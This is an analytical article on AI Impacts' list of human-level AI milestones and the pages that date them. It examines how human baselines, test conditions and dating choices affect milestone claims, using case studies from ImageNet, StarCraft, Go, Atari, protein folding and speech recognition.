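# AI Impacts' list of human-level performance milestones achieved by AI

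## What the list contains and how to read an entry

AI Impacts is a small research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Katja Grace co-founded it and leads its research. The group says it aims to help answer "decision-relevant questions" about AI, such as when machines will have all the capacities of people and how fast progress will be around that point. Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and AI Impacts counts 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round. The group also writes reference pages on single questions. In early 2023, AI Impacts (2023) announced that all of its research pages were now on a public wiki. The pages had always worked like a wiki, with staff revising them as they learned more. Visitors can read the wiki and send in comments, but they cannot edit the list of milestones.

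The wiki covers human-level milestones in one long page and a set of six shorter ones, though no page has "human-level milestones" in its title. The long page, "Capabilities of state-of-the-art AI, 2024" (the capabilities list), is an inventory of things that named AI systems could do. The six shorter pages, from October 2020 (the range pages), each take one task, such as Go, and date AI's progress from the level of a human beginner to the level of the best people, or near it. A separate list that is easy to confuse with this one appears under the heading "Human Level Performance Milestones" in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), by AI Index, a group based at Stanford University.

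The capabilities list opens with the description "some noteworthy capabilities of current state-of-the-art AI". This is a looser standard than a list of milestones would have, because a capability can be noteworthy without matching any human's performance, and the newest system with that capability need not be the first.

### The seven categories

The capabilities list has 49 entries under seven headings. This count treats each separate statement as one entry and excludes picture captions and links to demonstrations.

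Games come first, with twelve entries. They cover board games, poker, the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, and Diplomacy, where players have to negotiate with one another. In 2017, for example, AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in under eight hours each. One entry records a weakness in the best Go programs, which people can beat using strategies that researchers found with machine learning in 2022.

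Ten entries cover language, and half of them concern GPT-4, the large language model OpenAI released in 2023. The others include Google Translate and Ithaca, a system that restored missing text in ancient Greek inscriptions with 62% accuracy. Another eleven entries cover images. Some of these are for systems that interpret images, for instance by labelling faces, reading lips or analysing medical scans. The rest are for systems that generate them, including DALL-E 3 (images from a written description), VideoPoet (short videos) and a system that copies a person's handwriting.

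Audio has six entries, on reading text aloud, transcribing speech, imitating voices and composing songs. Robotics has five: self-driving cars under human supervision, a racing drone, a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube, a robot that performed keyhole surgery on four pigs, and Atlas, a humanoid that can do backflips. Biology has three, the best known being AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Mathematics has two: AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

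### One entry taken apart

A typical entry is one sentence with a footnote. For example, the fourth entry under games lists the year 2020 and the system Agent57, a program that learns video games by playing them. The task is "all 57 Atari games", a standard set of old console games that researchers use to test such programs, and the comparison is "above average human level". The footnote cites a paper by Badia and colleagues, *Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*.

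The year applies to the whole set of 57 games, so an earlier program may have already passed the average person at any one of them, or even at fifty. The word "all" also doesn't specify the margin, so a program could qualify if it barely beats the average person at one game and easily beats everyone at another.

A human baseline is the measured human performance that an AI result is compared with. In the Agent57 entry, the baseline is the "average human", meaning some average of human scores at each game. The reader has to check the footnote to find out whose scores were averaged and how long those people had practised. "Human-level" means equal to a stated human baseline on a stated task. The term is uninformative without a baseline, because a program can match a novice and still be hopeless against a professional. "Superhuman" means better than the best known human performance on the task.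 The Agent57 entry doesn't support that word, even though the title of the paper cited in its footnote includes "outperforming" and "human".

The next entry shows how important the conditions can be. EfficientZero, from 2021, played 26 Atari games at 109% of median human performance after learning from only two hours of play. It is on the list because it learned so quickly, even though it played fewer games than the earlier 57. A summary with only the year, system and score would omit the learning time.

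Not every entry has all the parts, and the year is the least dependable of them. "In 2022" usually dates an event, such as the drone's victories, while "from 2023" dates the system but doesn't show when it first managed the feat. The Google Translate entry uses "as of 2020", which dates only the observation. The entries for Atlas, self-driving cars, the voice changer Koe and Google's medical imaging systems have no year.

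### Which people the AI has matched

An entry's comparison determines whether it can serve as a human-level milestone, so the table sorts all 49 entries by comparison.

| Comparison in the entry | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| The best humans, or a standing record | 4 | AlphaZero, MuZero, the racing drone, AlphaTensor |
| Professionals and other experts | 7 | Pluribus (poker), OpenAI Five against a professional Dota 2 team, AlphaStar (StarCraft), DeepNash (Stratego), Tacotron 2 (reading aloud), Whisper (transcription), AlphaGeometry |
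| Average people, or the general run of players | 6 | Agent57, EfficientZero, OpenAI Five in public matches, CICERO (Diplomacy), PaLM (a language model), Sensetime (faces) |
| A benchmark's human score | 1 | A system for natural language inference |
| People, but no indication of which | 3 | GPT-4 on exams, LipNet (lip-reading), Google's medical imaging systems |
| None | 28 | DALL-E 3, Atlas, AlphaFold 2 and 25 others |

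A few of these placings are judgement calls. DeepNash won 84% of its games against "top expert human players", but they were the top players on one website, so it is counted with the experts. AlphaTensor broke a 50-year record for multiplying one size of matrix in one kind of arithmetic. The entry mentions no person, but the record was the best anybody had found. PaLM could go in either of two rows because it beat the average person on BIG-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems). Moving any one of these would change the row counts by only one and would not affect the overall pattern.

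Of the 49 entries, 21 compare the AI with people. Ten of the 12 game entries do, but only 11 of the other 37. This is probably because a game comes with opponents, and often with a ranking of thousands of players, so anyone who builds a game-playing program can easily compare it with people. CICERO, for example, placed in the top 10% of people on a Diplomacy website who had played more than one game. No such ranking exists for people who make pictures to order, so DALL-E 3's entry just describes what it can draw.

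In three of the 21 entries, the AI did not quite match human performance. Listeners gave Tacotron 2's speech an average of 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for professional recordings. Whisper came "close to" professional transcribers, and AlphaGeometry was "approaching" the level of an Olympiad gold medallist. In the other 18, the AI equalled or beat the people it was compared with, though it is unclear from three of those entries who the people were.

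The 28 entries in the bottom row don't necessarily describe weaker systems. AlphaFold 2's entry gives its typical error as 0.96 ångström, about the width of an atom, measured against real protein structures. The entry has no human score, and it is hard to see what a useful one would be, since nobody works out protein shapes to that precision in their head. For other entries, a human score would make sense but is missing. GPT-4 solved 67% of the programming problems in a test called HumanEval and 92% of a set of elementary school math word problems, but there are no scores for competent adults to compare these with. Google Translate's score measures how closely its output resembles a human translator's version, but the entry has no figure for how a second human translator would score on the same measure.

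### What the page lacks

The capabilities list is of limited use as a record of milestones because of three omissions. It does not define "human-level", although the phrase appears in the entries for GPT-4's exams and Google's medical imaging. It gives no rule for inclusion beyond "some noteworthy", so a task's absence is not evidence that AI had failed at it. It also has no separate field for the date when an AI first reached the level in question.

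The third gap follows from the page's purpose, which is to show the current state of the art. Editors therefore have good reason to replace an old system with a better one, which also removes the older date. Someone compiling first dates would keep the old system even after better ones appeared.

The original plan was somewhat broader. In December 2022, Stewart and Grace (2022) listed the project among work in progress as "Noteworthy capabilities and limitations of state-of-the-art AI". The list mostly leaves out limitations, apart from the entry on beating Go programs, a remark that self-driving cars are prone to occasional mistakes, and a few similar hedges.

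### How old the text is

Harlan Stewart and Zach Stein-Perlman of the AI Impacts staff compiled the page. They had begun by 22 November 2022, the retrieval date in the footnotes for Whisper and for a system that reconstructs images from brain activity. AI Impacts announced the finished page, with "2023" in the title, in its newsletter for the first quarter of 2023. Newer systems were added later, including DALL-E 3, whose footnote has a retrieval date of 31 October 2023.

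AI Impacts' *Capabilities of state-of-the-art AI, 2024* had that year in its title by January 2024. On 24 January, Stewart changed the page's "last updated" date from 3 January to 24 January. The saved comparison of the two versions shows no other difference, but the earlier version was only six minutes old, so he had probably just finished a round of substantive edits. The page dates AlphaGeometry to 2024, so it was at most a few weeks old at the time.

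The counts and quotations above follow the page's text of 24 January 2024. Stewart edited the page again on 10 December 2024, making it 612 bytes longer. That is about a hundred words, enough for one or two entries with footnotes, though the edit may also have replaced existing text. AI Impacts' log of recent changes, which runs to late October 2026, shows no later edits to the page, so the "state of the art" in its title is that of 2024 at the latest.

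### The range pages

The range pages are closer to a true list of milestones, because AI Impacts built them around dates. They address one of the wiki's main questions, which is how wide the range of human performance is. If the gap between a novice and a champion is small compared with the whole distance AI has to cover, a program should cross it quickly. AI Impacts' wiki index lists six of these pages, on chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), StarCraft, classifying photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has the usual layout. A short table gives the start, end and length of three periods: from the first attempt to beginner level, from beginner level to superhuman, and from superhuman onward.

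Beginner level is the performance of a person with little or no training in the task. The crossing time is the number of years between AI reaching beginner level and AI reaching top human level. AI Impacts seems to have considered other ways of dividing the range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that began from one of the group's research prompts, quotes a version that splits the range at "average human skill" instead.

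Chess makes the clearest example, because the game has a common scale for people and machines. An Elo rating is a score of playing strength in which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. In the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to take a share of the points equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half. Equal ratings give one half, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace put a human beginner at about 800. She found a machine at roughly that rating in 1957. In 2006 a program called Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Subtracting the first year from the second gives a crossing time of about 49 years. The final gap of 51 points is slim, worth an expected 57% of the points if the machine list and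 the human list really share one scale. (The wiki's change log marks the chess page as removed on 23 October 2026. AI Impacts also published it on its main website.)

AI Impacts uses "superhuman" in more than one sense. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) uses the word for AI systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. The range pages apply it to one task at a time, and sometimes loosely. For example, the StarCraft page by Korzekwa (2020) has a table row that ends at "superhuman" in 2018, based on AlphaStar's win over a strong professional who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship circuit. In the text, Korzekwa claims only "a broadly high professional level" for the program.

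## Deciding whether a result counts as human-level

Calling an AI result human-level involves five choices: which people to compare it with, how much training they should have, what conditions they and the AI should work under, how to score them, and how consistently the AI has to reach the human score. None has a single right answer, and some can change the date of a milestone by several years.

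The average person is a sensible comparison for things nearly everybody does, such as recognising faces, but less so for Go, which most people have never played. Professionals are a better choice if the question is whether AI could do paid work. The best person in the world is the strictest comparison, but it only works for tasks that people compete at, because otherwise nobody knows who the best person is.

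Untrained people often fail at a task for simple reasons, such as not knowing the rules. Trained people give a better idea of what humans can do, but comparing AI with them requires deciding how much practice is enough.

There is a good case for testing AI under human limits of speed and eyesight if the aim is to compare judgement. But speed is one of the main reasons to use a computer, so a test that limits it will understate what the AI can do in practice.

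A match between a person and a program gives a clear result, but only for those two players. A written test can compare thousands of people and programs, as long as the questions and marking are sound. An average score is good enough where mistakes do little harm, but in surgery or driving, a rare bad mistake can matter more than the average.

### ImageNet: which people, and how well trained

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010, and its programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain the scoring. Each photograph has only one correct label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A picture with the label "strawberry" might also show an apple, and it would be unfair to fail a program for answering "apple". The organisers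 therefore let a program give five answers per picture and counted it right if any of the five matched the label. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five answers miss:

top-5 error = (number of pictures with no match among the five answers) / (number of pictures)

The organisers also tried a stricter score that allowed only one answer, and another that penalised mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. All three scores put the contestants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error. That was a good reason when all the contestants were programs, but the three scores might not put a person and a program in the same order.

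AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five of the group's staff and friends. They got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit, so their scores partly reflect how patient they were. The trained level comes from an annotator in Russakovsky and colleagues' study, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more with a 5.1% error rate. A program first beat the median beginner in 2012 and the trained annotator in 2015, so AI took three years to cross the range between them.

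The start date depends heavily on which of the five people counts as the beginner. Russakovsky and colleagues list winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The crossing times below all use 2015 as the end date.

| Beginner | Correct | Error to beat | First winner to beat it | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the five | 74% | 26% | 2011 | 4 years |
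| Median | 81% | 19% | 2012 | 3 years |
| Best of the five | 89% | 11% | 2014 | 1 year |

So five people from one social circle are enough to lengthen the crossing time from one year to four. The margins in the first and last rows are also small. The 2011 winner beat the worst person by 0.2 percentage points, and the 2013 winner fell 0.7 points short of the best person.

The end date has the same weakness. Russakovsky and colleagues' second annotator practised on only 100 pictures and got 12.0% of the 258 test pictures wrong. A program beat that error rate in 2013, so using this annotator as the benchmark would have cut the median crossing time to one year. The second annotator also did slightly worse than the best of AI Impacts' supposedly untrained group, although the two worked under different conditions. Nearly half of the annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in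 the list of 1,000. Practice on this task therefore largely means learning which categories exist, including many dog breeds.

A more demanding standard would push the date later. Both annotators labelled 204 of the pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error as 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, so programs would not have beaten the pair until 2016 or 2017. This scoring is generous to people because the two annotators get ten guesses between them. The 204 pictures also seem to have been easier than the full test, since the 2014 winner had an error of 4.9% on them and 6.7% overall.

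The 2015 date is sound for AI beating the one well-practised annotator AI Impacts chose. That annotator's 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 pictures, so chance alone gives it a margin of about 1.1 points either way. AI Impacts cites a single network with a 4.49% error, which is inside that margin, but that year's winning entry had a 3.57% error, which is clearly outside it. The date is shaky for AI beating the best humans, because people don't compete at sorting ImageNet pictures and, as AI Impacts acknowledges, nobody knows how well a talented, highly trained person would do.

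AI tests often use small or poorly described groups of people for comparison. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue for stricter methods and offer a checklist for reporting them. A workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), reviews 113 human baselines for general-purpose AI models. Wei and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common.

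*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, lists what developers should report about a human baseline. They should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

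By this standard, AI Impacts described its five beginners fairly well. It reported how many there were, roughly who they were, the spread of their scores and the lack of a time limit, but not how many pictures each person labelled. If each labelled 100, a score of 81% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, about as large as the gap between the median and best scores.

### StarCraft: under what conditions

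AI Impacts dates its StarCraft milestone to 2018 on the range page and to 2019 in the capabilities list. The dates refer to different versions of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program by the AI company DeepMind, and these versions played under different conditions.

The 2018 date comes from a set of private matches. On 19 December, AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, a strong professional who plays as MaNa. A week earlier it had beaten another professional, TLO, by the same score, though TLO was playing as an alien race he didn't normally use. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and players soon complained that AlphaStar had unfair advantages. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines the two main complaints, which were about the camera and speed.

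A human player sees one screenful of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from both players until they scout them. This meant it didn't have to look around and could more easily fight in several places at once.

Speed was harder to judge. Players measure it in actions per minute, and by that raw measure AlphaStar was slower. In the second game it averaged 180 actions per minute against MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached a rate of 495 against his 615. But MaNa peaked early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar's bursts came during battles, and every action was precise.

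Korzekwa therefore compared speeds in combat only. In 15 recorded games between professionals, peak speeds in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute. Once he set aside wasted clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting, he couldn't say with confidence that anyone had exceeded 450. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though he warned that he wasn't an expert player and had to judge by eye what counted as combat.

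In January 2019, MaNa also played one game under stricter conditions, against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera, and he won. This version had had only half as much training as the ones that beat him. In DeepMind's internal league, versions with that amount of training had lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa. MaNa also found a tactic that the program kept failing to counter. His win could be due to the camera, the reduced training or the tactic, and one game isn't enough to separate these explanations.

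AI Impacts' capabilities list gives 2019 for StarCraft II because AlphaStar reached the rank of Grandmaster that year, using a camera and with a limit on its clicks. Only the top 200 players in each region hold this rank. DeepMind had entered the new version anonymously in the ordinary European rankings, where most opponents didn't know they were facing a program. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* (Kahn, 2019), it could defeat 99.8% of human players. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind estimated that 50 to 100 people in the world could still beat it.

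The 2019 result is better evidence of how good AlphaStar's decisions were, because AlphaStar had much less help from speed and sight than in 2018. The 2018 result is still useful for judging whether a program could beat a professional by any means. But the 2019 result supports the range page's "superhuman" label no better than the 2018 result does, since dozens of people were probably better than AlphaStar in 2019.

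The start of the range is uncertain too. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) dates beginner-level AI play to 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. That date is for the original StarCraft, but AlphaStar played the sequel, so the crossing time is measured between milestones in two different games.

### Go: what a win shows

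In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, but three games are too few to show that it was better overall. In October, DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasoned that if the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version would beat him more than half the time. She therefore settled on 2017 as a reasonable date for top human-level play.

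The 11% follows from the Elo formula. Winning 89% of games implies a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.89/0.11), or about 363 points. If the May version was 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, it would win 11% of its games against him, and the October version would be his equal. If the May version was any better than that, the October version was ahead of him.

The match result makes it unlikely that the May version was so weak. With an 11% chance of winning each game, it would have won at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time. Grace's conclusion therefore looks fairly safe, provided Elo points can be added this way.

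Adding them up assumes that each player has a single level of strength that holds against every opponent. This implies that strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock, paper, scissors is the standard counterexample. Transitivity could fail in Go as well, since a new program might beat its predecessor by exploiting a quirk of that program, which wouldn't help against Ke Jie.

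Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that wins at Go are not always transitive. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be much stronger than any human. Yet amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo could beat the new program.

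The trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the program's games. The researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same approach against several other leading programs.

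This doesn't overturn the 2017 date, but it narrows what the date means.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo rather than AlphaGo, and there is no sign that Ke Jie knew of any such trick in 2017. Among players who are trying to play good Go, wins seem to follow a consistent ranking. For example, the program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo. So 2017 is a reasonable date for AI overtaking the best humans at ordinary play, but people could still beat top programs years later.

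Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attack had almost stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

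- KataGo's developers had continued the special training and added more positions. A new attacker still won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. A fresh attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computing, then won 81% of games at a moderate search depth.
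- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It fell for the ring trick as well.

The defences helped against attacks that the programs had already faced, and deeper search made some of the new attacks less effective. But none of the defences carried over to new variants, which human players find no harder to handle than the old ones. A KataGo developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the research, that the number of possible ring fights is combinatorially large. That may be why training on some of them leaves the programs vulnerable to so many others.

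### Humanity's First Exam: how consistently

KataGo is superhuman on average but has a weakness that an opponent can trigger at will. In a test with no opponent, occasional failures are easier to miss, especially if each question comes up only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to find them. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions.

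Kelly and colleagues tested 18 AI models and scored them in several ways. On a single try, the best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Under a stricter score, a model got credit for a family of related questions only if it succeeded consistently across those questions and repeated tries. The same five averaged 85.8% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The choice of score mattered even more for weaker models. One solved nearly every family at least once in four tries, but only 19% of families consistently.

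Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The top models averaged 85.8%, not far below that, so they don't necessarily have a defect beyond the mistakes already visible on a single try. Still, small error rates add up quickly when a job requires several correct answers in a row.

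The same arithmetic applies to people. Someone who gets 98% of easy questions right will get four in a row right only about 92% of the time, so a fair test of human-level consistency would compare AI with people's scores on whole families of questions, not with a perfect score. The kind of mistake also matters. 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

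## Checking an entry's source and date

The one-sentence entries on the capabilities list leave out much of what a reader needs to judge a milestone. Checking an entry takes five steps:

1. Open the cited source. If it is an encyclopaedia article or a news story, follow its references back to whoever measured the result.
2. Find the human comparison: who the people were, how many took part, and whether they did the same task as the AI.
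3. Separate three dates: when the AI achieved the result, when the first public version of the paper (the preprint) appeared, and when a journal published it. The first is the date of the milestone.
4. Search for an earlier system that had already reached the same level.
5. Search for later corrections, especially by people who didn't build the system.

### Lip-reading and Atari: finding the human comparison

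According to AI Impacts, LipNet "reached superhuman performance in lip-reading" in 2016. *LipNet* (Assael, Shillingford and colleagues, 2016) compares the program with three hearing-impaired members of an Oxford student disability group who could lip-read. The three lip-readers learned the format of the sentences, watched ten minutes of practice videos with the answers, and then transcribed 300 clips. They got 52.3% of the words right on average, and the best of them got about 64%. LipNet got 88.6%.

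LipNet clearly beat these three people, but they were volunteers from one university, and nobody had picked them as the best lip-readers available, so "superhuman" is too strong a word for the result. The task was also too narrow to represent lip-reading in general. Every sentence had six words in a fixed order, such as "place red at C zero again". Four of the words had only four options each, and the other two were a letter and a digit. Someone guessing at random would get about 19% of the words right.

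LipNet's best-known score, 95.2%, comes from an easier test, in which the program had trained on other clips of the same speakers. The three students have no score on that test. The choice of test also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. *NAVIR* (2026) lists a later system that cut LipNet's error rate from 4.8% to 1.83% on familiar speakers, but only from 11.4% to 10.21% on new ones.

The Agent57 entry, "above average human level" on 57 Atari games, depends on a baseline that many researchers share. They put each game on a common scale:

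score = 100% × (program − random play) / (human baseline − random play)

A program that moves at random scores 0%, and one that equals the baseline scores 100%. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report scores above 100% on every game, though they acknowledge that the baseline may underestimate what people can do.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde describe the usual baseline as a beginner's and compare it with human world records for 58 games. On the scale above, the median record was about 4,400%. An earlier program, Rainbow, had a median score of 200%, apparently twice as good as a person. When Toromanoff and colleagues rescaled its scores so that the record counted as 100%, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

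The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because they usually had to stop after 30 minutes, while record holders may have played for several hours. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the time limit raised its median only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes counting the games in which a program matches or beats the human record. That count would be a better basis for calling a program "superhuman" than Agent57's 57 out of 57.

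Programs had passed the baseline on most of the games before 2020. Badia and colleagues report 52 games for R2D2, from 2018, and 51 for MuZero, from 2019. Agent57 also passed it on the last few, including Skiing, where the game penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run.

### AlphaFold 2: separating the dates

AI Impacts describes AlphaFold 2 as "from 2022", but the milestone belongs to 2020. The paper cited in its footnote, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* by Jumper, Evans and colleagues, was published on 15 July 2021. The program had already competed in CASP14, a contest that ran from May to July 2020. CASP uses protein structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public, so entrants can't look up the answers.

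The result is solid, with AlphaFold 2's median error about a third of the next best entrant's. The first AlphaFold competed in the previous contest two years earlier, but Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as a completely different model, so the earlier result doesn't justify an earlier date. The list's entry still has no human comparison, so correcting the year dates a scientific advance more accurately but doesn't establish a human-level milestone.

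MuZero's entry has a smaller error of the same kind. AI Impacts gives 2020, the year of the journal article, although the preprint came out in 2019. AlphaZero's date, 2017, is the year of its preprint, so the two programs appear three years apart on the list instead of two.

### Chess and draughts: looking for earlier systems

AI Impacts credits AlphaZero with learning chess, shogi and Go "better than the best human players" in 2017. The cited paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 100-game matches against leading programs but no games against people. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In shogi, it beat Elmo 90 times and lost eight. The claim about people is a reasonable inference from the strength of these programs, but it implies that other programs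 already played better than the best humans.

Silver and colleagues identify the landmark as the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's Deep Blue. Shogi programs had also beaten human champions before AlphaZero. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was new because it was both general and strong. The same method learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, while earlier chess programs relied on knowledge that experts had built in.

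The entry's "less than 8 hours of training each" refers to how long AlphaZero took to overtake an existing program in each game, which was four hours in chess, under two in shogi and eight in Go. During that time, 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games, so the hours are a poor measure of how much practice AlphaZero had.

AI Impacts' chess range page has yet another date, 2006, when Rybka's rating passed Kasparov's. AI Impacts doesn't use 1997 because winning a match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. That is fair, since Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, and Kasparov would have won the match if he had won one of the games he lost. Choosing 1997 would cut the crossing time from 49 years to 40.

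The 2006 date has weak sources, though. AI Impacts' footnotes cite a Wikipedia article for the two ratings and a Reddit discussion for the argument about Deep Blue. The 1957 start comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above beginner level in about 1950. These problems could move the start by several years, but the conclusion that chess took decades would still hold.

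The evidence for draughts is thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia, where Grace found enough discrepancies to call the data "somewhat unreliable". She dates beginner-level play to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. Her indirect argument is that the program was probably at least as good as a beginner, because IBM's share price reportedly rose by 15 points after shareholders saw it. Her footnote has better evidence from the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who writes that the program could easily beat novices.

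In 1962, Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. According to Schaeffer, Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966 and had apparently made his name by beating local players. The win shows the program was better than a beginner, but not that it had reached master level. Grace's text uses the win to date beginner-level play to 1962 at the latest, but her table gives "<1961".

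The end date is 1994, when the checkers program Chinook won the world title. Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Grace lists this as "superhuman" in her table but claims in the text only that Chinook was close to the best player's level. Six draws can't show which of two closely matched players is better.

A safer date is 2007, when Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and worked out how to achieve it. A program that follows their solution can't lose, although it might be worse than a person at exploiting a weak opponent's mistakes. Measured from 1956, the crossing time is 38 years if Chinook was already superhuman in 1994, and up to 51 if it wasn't.

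### Speech: a missing milestone

The capabilities list describes Whisper (2022) as "close to" professional transcribers. This fairly summarizes *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which compares Whisper with five transcription services on 25 recordings. The four services that used only people had error rates a fraction of a percentage point below Whisper's. The fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, did best, with an error rate 1.15 points below Whisper's.

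But AI Impacts leaves out an earlier and stronger claim. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, announced that a Microsoft system had matched professionals at transcribing telephone calls. Their measure was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / (words actually spoken)

The test had two parts: Switchboard, with conversations between strangers on a set topic, and CallHome, with calls between friends and relatives. A few months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM measured human performance again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and found that people could do considerably better.

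| Who transcribed | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best professional, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was only about 21 words out of 21,400. Microsoft's and IBM's human scores differ because the companies used different transcription procedures. Microsoft included the recordings in a transcription firm's normal weekly work, where one person transcribed them and a second corrected the errors. IBM had three people transcribe everything independently, listening several times, and a fourth check their work. After the check, all three beat Microsoft's human scores, mainly because they missed fewer words on CallHome.

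Microsoft's baseline is better for judging whether a machine could replace ordinary commercial transcription, and IBM's is better for measuring how well people can do the task. IBM's decision to use the best of its three transcribers also mattered, because its system would have narrowly beaten the least accurate one, whose error rate on Switchboard was 5.6%.

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. A complete list could therefore date parity on Switchboard to 2016 or 2017, depending on the baseline. It should also note that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, which helped the machines. IBM's measurement contradicts the 2016 claim of parity on CallHome, since the system's 11.0% error rate is far worse than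 the 6.8% IBM measured for human transcription.

### The bar exam: searching for corrections

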